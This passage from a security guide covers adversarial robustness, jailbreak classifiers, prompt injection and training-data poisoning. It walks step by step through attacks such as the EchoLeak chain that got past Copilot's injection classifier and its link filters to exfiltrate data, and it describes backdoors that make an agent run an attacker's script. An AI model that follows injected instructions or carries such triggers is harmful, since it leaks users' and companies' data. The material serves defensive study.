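Part of that gap comes from better network designs, so Bunzel also compared robust models with undefended models of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust models scored 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10, 17.5 lower on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 lower on ImageNet, a collection of larger photos in 1,000 classes. About half of these comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the average difference on CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0 points and the other two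 barely change.

Larger training runs help models resist these changes. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) raised the record for robust accuracy on ImageNet by 11.4 points with a model trained on DataComp-1B, a much larger dataset. But few companies that want to check refund photos could afford a similar training run.

### Adaptive attacks

All these figures are upper limits, because someone may find a better attack. In 2018, a series of adaptive attacks, which attackers design with knowledge of the defence, changed how researchers test robustness.

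*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences presented as able to withstand white-box attacks, all from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven only hid the gradient. Small changes to each image could still fool the model, but an attacker who followed the gradient in the usual way would not find them.

Some of these defences cleaned up the image before classifying it, using a step that has no usable gradient. Because a cleaned image looks much like the original, Athalye and colleagues ran the cleaning step normally but computed the gradient as if the step had changed nothing. This gradient was slightly wrong each time, but following it over many steps led to an adversarial example. Other defences altered the image at random, which made each gradient unreliable, so the researchers averaged over many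 random versions, as an attacker would for a physical object. Defences that passed the image through a long chain of computation made the gradient vanish or explode. For these, the researchers rewrote the problem so that they didn't have to follow the gradient through the chain.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner completely broke six of the seven defences that hid the gradient and partly broke the seventh. Four of the seven fell to 0% accuracy under attack. Adversarial training, developed by Mądry and colleagues, was one of the two defences that did not hide the gradient. It kept 47% accuracy, about what they had reported.

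Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a defence is only hiding the gradient. A one-step attack may beat a many-step one, or a black-box attack may beat a white-box one, even though the white-box attacker has more information. Random guessing may find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. An attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, since the attacker could swap in a completely different picture, so a failure means the attack is flawed.

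Standard tests still overstate the robustness of some models, though by smaller margins. MeanSparse scored 75.28% on AutoAttack, which would put it first on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, but an attack fitted to its design lowered its score to 73.10%. Another model dropped from 71.28% to 64.20%. RobustBench welcomes such attacks but notes that they cannot be standardised, because each has to suit a particular defence. An engineer choosing a defence should therefore ask who has tried to break it and how hard they tried. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) later applied the same question to defences for language models.

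### Randomised smoothing

A mathematical guarantee would end this contest, at least for the attacks it covers. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives one that works with any classifier. The system makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. A small change to the original image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a small share of the answers, too few to alter the result when one class leads by a wide margin.

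Let σ be the strength of the noise and p the share of votes that the winning class is sure to get. Its prediction then can't change as long as the attacker's alteration is smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 97.7%, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2 and R is about 1.0. This measures the overall size of the alteration: square the change to each pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 1, add up the squares and take the square root. Cohen and colleagues explain that an attacker with a budget of 1.0 could change one pixel by the full 255, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each.

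The certificate guarantees that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same within that radius, but not that the answer is right. It also covers only changes that are small by this measure. The attacker in RobustBench's ImageNet test may change every value by 4 out of 255, which in a photo 224 pixels square can add up to about 6.1, far beyond a radius of 1.0. Rotating the vase or photographing it in different light could also exceed the radius.

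Certification also has practical limits. The system can only estimate p by sampling, so Cohen and colleagues accepted a 0.1% chance that any given certificate was wrong. They used 100,000 noisy copies per certificate, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photo on the hardware of the time. A prediction without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the system gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close, and an attacker could deliberately cause more close votes. Their classifier's ordinary accuracy on ImageNet was 57%, and it was both correct and certified at a radius of 1.0 for 37% of photos. The accuracy figures are from 2019, but the limits on what a certificate covers follow from the theorem and still apply.

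### Jailbreaks and safety classifiers

Language models are vulnerable to a related attack called a jailbreak, in which a user writes an input that gets the model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. An image attacker has to keep the change small, but a jailbreaker can write anything, so there is no obvious ε to train against or radius to certify. The main defence is to have separate classifiers check the conversation and block harmful content.

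Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for this approach. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original system. The developers write a "constitution", a set of rules about permitted and forbidden content, and use it to generate training examples for two classifiers. One checks the user's message, and the other checks the reply as the model writes it.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* announcement reports that jailbreaks in automated tests succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, although the earlier announcement described the increase in refusals as not statistically significant. Anthropic also offered rewards to people who could break the system,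 and participants found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on most forbidden questions in a subject.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement, which reads the request and the reply together because some attacks had worked when each looked harmless to a classifier on its own. This took more computation, which the team reduced by adding a lightweight first check called a probe. The probe is a linear classifier whose features are numbers the language model already computes while writing its reply. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system combines both scores to decide what to block.

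The team ran the new system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. Anthropic estimates that the system needs about 1% more computing power. Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on roughly 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as one that produced detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, but nobody got detailed answers to all eight.

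The drop in compute is impressive, but the other improvements are less certain. Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% with the original design to 0.05% with the new one. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, which makes the fall about a third. The 0.05% includes any justified refusals, so the rate of false refusals may be lower.

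Red teamers had found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the older design in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, they would be expected to find between three and four in 198,000 attempts, and would have roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none by luck. The new system is probably harder to break, but a single discovery is weak evidence. Cunningham and colleagues also disclose that experts working outside the reward programme, with substantial effort and automated tools, found universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version.

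These tests covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company that wants to block something else needs its own rules, training data and red team. Excellent weapons classifiers would not stop the retailer's assistant from writing computer code for a stranger.

### When the model stays vulnerable

An engineer who can't make a model robust can still make attacks slower and less profitable. The retailer could limit how many photos each account submits, reject repeated uploads of nearly the same picture, and return a decision without a score. These measures hinder a customer who learns by trial and error, but they do little against someone who prepares the photo on a substitute model and submits it once, or who opens hundreds of accounts. Limits may help more against jailbreaks, which can take a lot of work to develop. The one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's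 final test took 30 hours to find, and a service that suspends accounts after a few blocked attempts would make such vulnerabilities harder to find.

The engineer can also add checks that fail in different ways. If two checks each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% do when they make the same mistakes. A second image classifier is a weak check on the first because adversarial examples transfer between models. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's judgements overlapped less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' did with each other, and that pairing the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks. Even better, the retailer can check things that no photo can alter, such as the courier's delivery record and the customer's history of claims.

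Finally, the model shouldn't make expensive decisions alone. The retailer could let the classifier approve small refunds, up to a yearly limit for each customer, and send larger claims to an employee. The employee will make mistakes too, but tiny changes to the pixels are unlikely to cause them, because a person looking at the altered photo still sees an intact vase.

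## How does prompt injection work, and how do engineers limit the damage?

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into something a model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its user or operator. A jailbreak is usually attempted by the user, whereas a prompt injection can make an assistant act against the user's interests. In the indirect form, the attacker never talks to the model and only leaves text where an agent will find it.

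### Instructions and data in one stream

Developers can put labels around the documents a model retrieves and train the model to give the labelled text less weight. But the labels are tokens in the same sequence as everything else, and nothing outside the model enforces them. Whether the model ignores an instruction inside a labelled document depends on its training, and an attacker can keep trying different wordings until one works.

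The defence against SQL injection relies on SQL's formal grammar, which lets the database identify the commands before it adds the customer's entry. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that natural language has no grammar that would let software make the same separation. People also ask assistants to follow instructions in documents, such as the steps in a returns policy.

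David C worries that security staff who know SQL injection will expect prompt injection to be just as fully fixable. He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its access. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

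### A theft through the retailer's assistant

Suppose the retailer gives its support staff a version of the assistant that reads incoming emails, looks up customer records and shows its answers on a web page. An attacker sends an email that seems to be about a late parcel. Further down, the attacker has included instructions for the assistant to collect the names and addresses of recent customers and put them into the web address of an image.

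Later, an employee asks for a summary of the morning's emails, and the software passes the hostile email to the model along with the others. The model calls the record-lookup tool and then writes a summary that includes the image. When the employee's browser requests the image to display it, the request carries the names and addresses to the attacker's server, and the employee sees at most a broken picture.

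This theft works only if the assistant reads hostile text, has access to private records and can send data out. If it read only messages from staff, the attacker would have no way to give it instructions. If it couldn't look up records, it might follow the email's instructions but would have nothing to send. If the web page couldn't load images from other sites, and the assistant had no other way to send data out, the addresses would reach only the employee's screen.

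An assistant that answers customers' emails has to read text from strangers, so the retailer would have to restrict its access to customer records and its channels for sending data out. The retailer could limit each lookup to the records of the customer who sent the email, so that an attacker could steal only their own data. Closing every channel is difficult because web searches, calendar invitations and shared documents can carry data out, just as images can. These measures also only prevent data theft. Hostile text could still cause the assistant to approve a refund or give the employee a false summary, neither of which requires sending data out.

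### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search the emails, files and messages an employee has access to. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that a single email from outside could make Copilot leak confidential data. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how the attack worked. The attacker couldn't use Copilot or see anything inside the company, and only needed to get an email delivered to a Copilot user.

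Copilot had to retrieve the email before it could do any harm. The researchers therefore filled it with sections on subjects that employees often ask about, such as onboarding and leave of absence, and repeated the hostile instructions in each one, as Willison (2025) describes. They then had to get past several safeguards:

1. A Microsoft classifier checked incoming text for injected instructions. The researchers worded theirs as an ordinary request to the human recipient, and the classifier let them through. The email also directed Copilot not to mention it, so the answer wouldn't reveal its source.
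2. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, because a link can carry stolen data in its address. The filter recognised the usual way of writing a link but missed a variant that gives the address on a separate line. At this stage, the employee would still have had to click on the link.
3. The researchers replaced the link with an image, which the employee's software would try to load automatically.
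4. A browser policy allowed images only from approved sites. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other web addresses on request, so the researchers sent the data through it.

People call this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to click on anything. The employee does have to ask Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email, but this is a normal way to use Copilot.

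Only the first safeguard was designed to recognise prompt injection. The others were conventional controls on what a web page may show and load, and any one of them would have blocked the zero-click theft if it had worked as intended. Microsoft could therefore close this route without making the model immune to hostile instructions. It fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Labs published the details in June, and reported no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while its rating in the US National Vulnerability Database was 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

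Aim Labs named the technique an "LLM Scope Violation", though Willison saw no need for a new term. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, correctly suggested that other assistants might have the same weakness. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes ShadowLeak, in which hidden text in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent search a Gmail inbox and send what it found to an attacker. The agent sent the data from the provider's side, so a company watching its employees' browsers might never have seen it.

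The security company PromptArmor found a similar weakness in Rovo, an assistant made by the software company Atlassian. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reports an attack that sent work tickets and internal documents to the attacker's logs. It needed no click from the user and worked even when an organisation had restricted web search. In August 2026, Mascellino reported that Atlassian had fixed a flaw that let one crafted link make Rovo send out company data (*Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*).

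TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that Microsoft also patched a chain of Copilot flaws that combined malicious links with false entries in the assistant's long-term memory. In December 2026, Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* reported three more zero-click methods, collectively called ReLeak.

### Defences that act on the model or its text

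One family of defences is meant to stop the model from following hostile instructions. Engineers can add to the prompt, either by marking which text is trusted and which is not (spotlighting) or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text (prompt sandwiching). They can also train the model on examples of attacks so that it learns to ignore them, or use detectors, which are separate models that look for injections and block or remove them.

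MELON, a defence against prompt injection, runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless instruction to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the untrusted text in those results, and MELON raises an alarm.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 such defences, two of which mainly target jailbreaks. The developers of most of these defences had reported near-zero attack success rates, but they had usually tested against fixed collections of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence, using gradients, an attacker model trained through trial and error, and a search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising attempts. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

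Many of their tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out tasks with simulated tools, such as a bank account or a workplace chat, and some of the data it reads contains injected instructions. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, which relies on training, the success rate rose from 2% for fixed attacks to 96% for adaptive ones. Three of the four detectors let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. MELON failed 76% of the time against an attacker who didn't know about it and 95% of the time against one who did.

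The successful attacks often looked reasonable. One attack got around sandwiching, a defence that reminds the model of the user's task, by presenting the malicious action as a step the model had to complete first. Detectors missed text that resembled an ordinary company rule, and they could not have caught it without also flagging a lot of harmless business email.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, when testing detectors, showed them the detector's confidence score after each attempt. A stranger emailing the retailer would have neither advantage. The results therefore show that someone can break these defences, but not how often an ordinary criminal would succeed. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. Skilled people may be a bigger concern than automated tools, since the human participants collectively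 broke the defences in every one of a selection of scenarios, while the automated search did so in 69% of them.

Agents that look at web pages have similar problems. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, built pop-ups that asked an agent to sign in again or prove it was human. The text was harmless, but the button led to a harmful destination, which a screenshot doesn't show. After the researchers adapted the pop-up to each defence over up to ten rounds, their attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average.

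### Defences that limit what the system can do

With the other family of defences, engineers assume that the model will sometimes follow a hostile instruction and limit the consequences. The simplest measure is least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access it needs for the task. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing information from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person.

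Engineers can also require a person to confirm risky actions, such as a large refund or an email to a new address. This works only if the person reads what they are approving. An employee who sees 50 such requests a day will probably start approving them without reading them, and an attacker can make a request look routine.

Information-flow control is a more ambitious defence in which software tracks where each piece of data came from and applies rules about where it may go, whatever the model outputs. One rule might stop customers' addresses from leaving the company, and another might stop the system from using text in an outsider's email to choose who receives a payment.

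### CaMeL step by step

Researchers at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich published an information-flow design called CaMeL in 2025. Ma, Li and colleagues describe how it works in *AutoDojo* (2026), as do Narisetty and colleagues. Suppose an employee at the retailer asks the assistant to find the latest email about a return and tell the sender when the refund will arrive.

1. A "privileged" model reads the employee's request but none of the emails or records. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email about a return, finds the order number, looks up the refund date and emails it to the sender.
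2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. To find the order number, the interpreter gives the email to a second, "quarantined" model. This model can read untrusted text but can't call any tools, so it can only return a value.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against policies that the developers have written. One policy might allow order details to go only to the email address on the customer's account.

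Instructions in the email to collect other customers' addresses can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never saw them. But the attacker can still influence the values the program uses. Hidden text might cause the quarantined model to return a stranger's order number, and the program would then look up the stranger's refund and try to email the details to the attacker. Only the policy in step 5 would stop this, so CaMeL's protection depends on developers writing suitable rules for every tool.

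CaMeL also has gaps that its developers acknowledge. Hostile text can still produce a misleading summary. The developers also demonstrated two side channels, which are indirect ways for information to escape. In one, an attacker causes an error, and whether the program stops reveals something about the private data.

The extra security makes the assistant less useful. With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection succeeded within the threat model. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many tokens. Ma and colleagues found a much larger drop in completed tasks with smaller models, even without an attack. GPT-4o-mini completed 66.7% of tasks undefended and 26.3% with CaMeL, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 70.2% to 40.4%. The drop may be larger because weaker models are worse at writing the programs.

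Some requests don't fit the design. If an employee asks the assistant to do whatever a customer's email requests, the privileged model can't plan the steps without reading the email. CaMeL can ask the employee to approve the action, but the employee may again approve it carelessly.

### The two families under the same attack

*AutoDojo* is useful because it tests both families with the same attacker. Ma and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, improve injections over six rounds. The model was told how many times each attempt had succeeded but nothing about the defence. A criminal who can count the payments that arrive but can't see why other attempts failed is in a similar position. The researchers tested ten defences on five small or inexpensive models, using 389 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal from AgentDojo.

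These are some of the results for GPT-4o-mini, the model that was easiest to attack:

| Defence | Type | Tasks completed without an attack | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Detector | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
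| DRIFT | System | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | System | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | System | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | System | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The adaptive attack sometimes did worse than the fixed one because Ma and colleagues required it to produce new text each time. A real attacker could use whichever worked better.

Fixed tests can be misleading, as one example with PIGuard shows. A user asked the agent to pay a bill that contained an injection. PIGuard removed most of the fixed attack, which openly gave the agent orders. The adaptive version contained no obvious command and looked like a normal invoice with updated payment details, which might also have fooled a person in an accounts department. PIGuard passed it on, and the agent paid the attacker.

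The system defences did better because they don't have to recognise hostile text. In Progent, a model writes rules about which tool calls a task needs, and ordinary software enforces them. ROPE blocks a sensitive action if a crucial detail, such as the payee, came from untrusted content.

Attacks also tend to succeed more often when the user leaves more of the task open. With the PIGuard detector in place, adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user specified the whole task, and 54.2% of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. The second figure comes from only 24 cases, but the pattern also appeared with other detectors.

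Ma and colleagues ran each test only once, and some of them had helped to develop ROPE, PIGuard and DRIFT. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, Progent reduced the share of tasks GPT-4o-mini completed from 46.7% to 6.7%, while with ROPE the model completed 43.3%. The researchers left CaMeL out of this test because it would have needed extensive new policies, and they note that it completed no AgentDyn tasks in an earlier evaluation.

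Narisetty and colleagues ran a second, smaller test of Progent. They work for LaunchSafe, which is developing its own agent security tools based on this approach. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with published weights, Progent reduced the average success rate of a fixed attack from 25.8% to 4.2%. The researchers then tried to trick the model that updates Progent's rules by describing the malicious action as routine and already approved. This attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time, perhaps because the gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey it.

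The averages include a set of office tasks on which no attack succeeded, even without a defence. Without those tasks, attacks succeed about 39% of the time with no defence, 6% with Progent and 4% with Progent under the adaptive attack. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under the fixed attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers tried only one handwritten attack template, a far weaker test than the one Nasr and colleagues applied to the other family of defences. Nobody has yet tested the system defences as thoroughly.

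### The arithmetic of repetition

A defence that stops 99% of attacks sounds strong, but an attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt has probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker could make 100 attempts by emailing 100 employees. To keep the chance of any success below 1%, the defence would have to stop all but about one attack in 10,000.

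Real attempts aren't independent. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, under adaptive attack. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last figure would have been about 99%. Attacks evidently succeeded quickly in some scenarios and kept failing in others. The formula can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker who learns from each failure improves over time.

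Engineers can reduce the number of attempts as well as the success rate. David C advises logging what the model reads, what it outputs and which tools it calls, because an attacker who is still refining an attack may cause a string of failed tool calls. If the retailer notices these and blocks the sender, the attacker may get five attempts instead of a hundred. Blocking won't help if the attacker practises on a copy of the same software.

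### Will better models solve the problem?

In the Google DeepMind paper *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues had 16 AI agents work together to find prompt injections. The agents formed eight teams, each starting with a different strategy. They shared notes on a whiteboard and could see the best attempts so far. Together they could query the target model up to 320 times in each of 100 scenarios.

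The attackers tried to make the model call a particular tool unrelated to the user's request, such as one for recording someone's blood pressure during a task about booking a tutor. Kurakin and colleagues chose mostly harmless actions to test whether a model sticks to its user's instructions, rather than just recognises danger. A model might resist more strongly if the injection asked for a password.

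The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt when the attacking agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker in the study:

| Model under attack | Resisted up to 150 queries | Resisted up to 320 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
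| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

For these tests, the researchers switched off Gemini's safety classifiers and Google's protections around the model, so the figures describe the models alone and not Google's products. In a separate test on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, they left the protections on for Gemini 3.6 Flash, and an attacker running on GLM-5.3 succeeded in six within 25 queries. The two tests used different attackers, goals and numbers of queries, so comparing them can't show how much the protections helped.

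Optimists can point to the Gemini models' rapid improvement. Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks in all 100 scenarios for 150 queries when the attacking agents ran on any of the Flash models. Kurakin and colleagues also report that fewer than 1% of the attacks collected in a large public competition work on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Even in *AutoDojo*, adaptive attacks on an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded only 1.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% for GPT-4o-mini. If this trend continues, successful injections may become too rare and expensive for most criminals to pursue.

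But attackers get better models too. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 queries in 73% of scenarios when the attackers ran on the same model, but in only 34% when they ran on Gemini 4 Argon. When the Argon attackers started without prepared strategies but could save what worked in one scenario for the next, that fell to 5%. General ability isn't enough to protect a model either, since the three models with published weights do well on standard benchmarks but resisted almost nothing. Like David C, OpenAI doubts there will be a complete fix, and Narisetty and colleagues quote it as calling the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

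The evidence supports the optimists' view that attacks will rarely succeed, but also the pessimists' view that no one can rule them out. For the retailer, a rare failure may be tolerable if the assistant can only reveal one customer's order status, but not if it can export the whole customer database. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool where a system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

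## How can a model be corrupted in training or stolen?

Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injections target a finished model, but data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants training data. The aim is often to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Other attackers try to steal a copy of the model without changing it.

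### Getting text into a training set

Developers take most of their early training text from the web, often through a public archive called Common Crawl. An attacker can't choose which pages a developer will use, but can publish text that the developer might collect. Some image collections are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy expired addresses and put new content there. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of a large image collection this way for about $60.

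Comment sections offer another route. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would reach the training data:

- Of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4% had comments.
- When the researchers replaced existing comments with their own text, the software that extracts text from web pages kept it 71.9% of the time.
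- About 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters that remove repetitive, non-English or low-quality pages.

Multiplying these figures gives 0.13%, or about one attempt in 750. To get 250 poisoned pages into the data, an attacker would have to post on roughly 190,000 pages, which is possible with automated software. The real number is probably higher, because the estimate assumes that every page with comments would accept the attacker's comment and that no moderator would delete it. Graf and colleagues also found that posting an online advert is unlikely to work, because the advert's text doesn't appear in the copy of the page that a crawler saves.

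Some opponents of AI already poison data openly. One service, Poison Fountain, gives AI companies' crawlers text and code with deliberate mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found defects in 66.5% of its code samples, yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public set of filters for training code, compared with 95.0% of real code. The filters check whether a file looks like normal code, and Poison Fountain's does. Common Crawl already contains 564 documents from this and similar tools. That is far too little to make a large model noticeably worse, but it shows that planted text can get into Common Crawl.

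### How a trigger becomes tied to a behaviour

The best-known poisoning experiments come from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tried to make models produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens.

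Training adjusts a model's weights to make each token in the training data more likely given the tokens before it. Training on a poisoned document therefore makes nonsense more likely after the trigger. If the trigger rarely appears in ordinary text, the rest of the training does little to reverse this, because text without the trigger has almost no effect on the association. The model behaves normally when the trigger is absent.

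Souly and colleagues trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), including 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

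The planted behaviour, suddenly writing nonsense, was fairly harmless and easy to notice. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it without further training. They didn't test whether it would survive the later training that turns a model into a helpful assistant. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

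Ordinary tests miss backdoors because the test questions don't contain the trigger. Trying every possible trigger isn't practical. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token phrases, and checking a million per second would take more than 30 years.

### Planting a harmful behaviour

In a follow-up study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a much more dangerous behaviour. They trained models from scratch and turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's address, which would let the attacker do almost anything the agent had permission to do.

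The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the early training data and kept all the later training clean. They tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could come up naturally on a computer at that company. This table gives the share of test requests on which the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries:

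| Model size (parameters) | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command. They also scored about as well as unpoisoned agents on standard tests, so those scores alone would have given a developer no reason for suspicion.

The most effective documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a routine software fix. Documents that imitated a conversation with a poisoned agent worked much less well, reaching only 3.2% with the largest model and the file-path trigger. The more effective documents are also harder for developers to filter out, because a filter can look for text laid out as a conversation more easily than for a false statement in a technical note.

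However, the attack needed far more than 250 documents. A poisoning rate of 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model issued the command on only 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. At Graf and colleagues' success rate, an attacker would have to post on more than 370 million pages to get 500,000 comments into the data. A few hundred documents can plant a simple behaviour, but nobody has shown that so few can reliably plant a dangerous one that survives the rest of training.

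It is also unclear whether larger models are safer. Hu and colleagues found larger models more vulnerable, but the largest they tested had only 4 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues used planted text to make models favour one company over another, and later training removed more of this bias from the larger models. The bias did not depend on a trigger, so ordinary training may have had more opportunities to correct it.

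### Searching a finished model for backdoors

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduced research towards a practical backdoor scanner for models with published weights. The scanner has the model generate a lot of text, which may repeat parts of poisoned documents the model memorised, and then looks for recurring phrases that change the model's behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

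This method depends on the model repeating what it memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the method on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor.

Another approach is to examine the weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used this method to find part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. The method found none of the 16 backdoors that Khilar then designed to evade it. In eight of those 16 models, the backdoor still worked every time.

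An engineer who can't rule out a backdoor can still limit what it could do. Hu and colleagues recommend isolating the agent, restricting its permissions and checking commands before they run. Similar measures limit prompt injection. If the retailer's assistant can't download and run scripts, an attacker can't use this backdoor against it. The same controls would do less to limit the harm from a model that writes subtly insecure code, because that harm comes when someone later uses the code.

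### Files, downloads and fine-tuning data

Most companies download or rent models instead of training their own, so they also depend on everyone who handled the model before them. The simplest attack hides a command in the model file and leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Pickle, a common format for saving Python objects, stores instructions for rebuilding the model, and an attacker can add any command to those instructions. The command runs when someone loads the file, before anyone uses the model.

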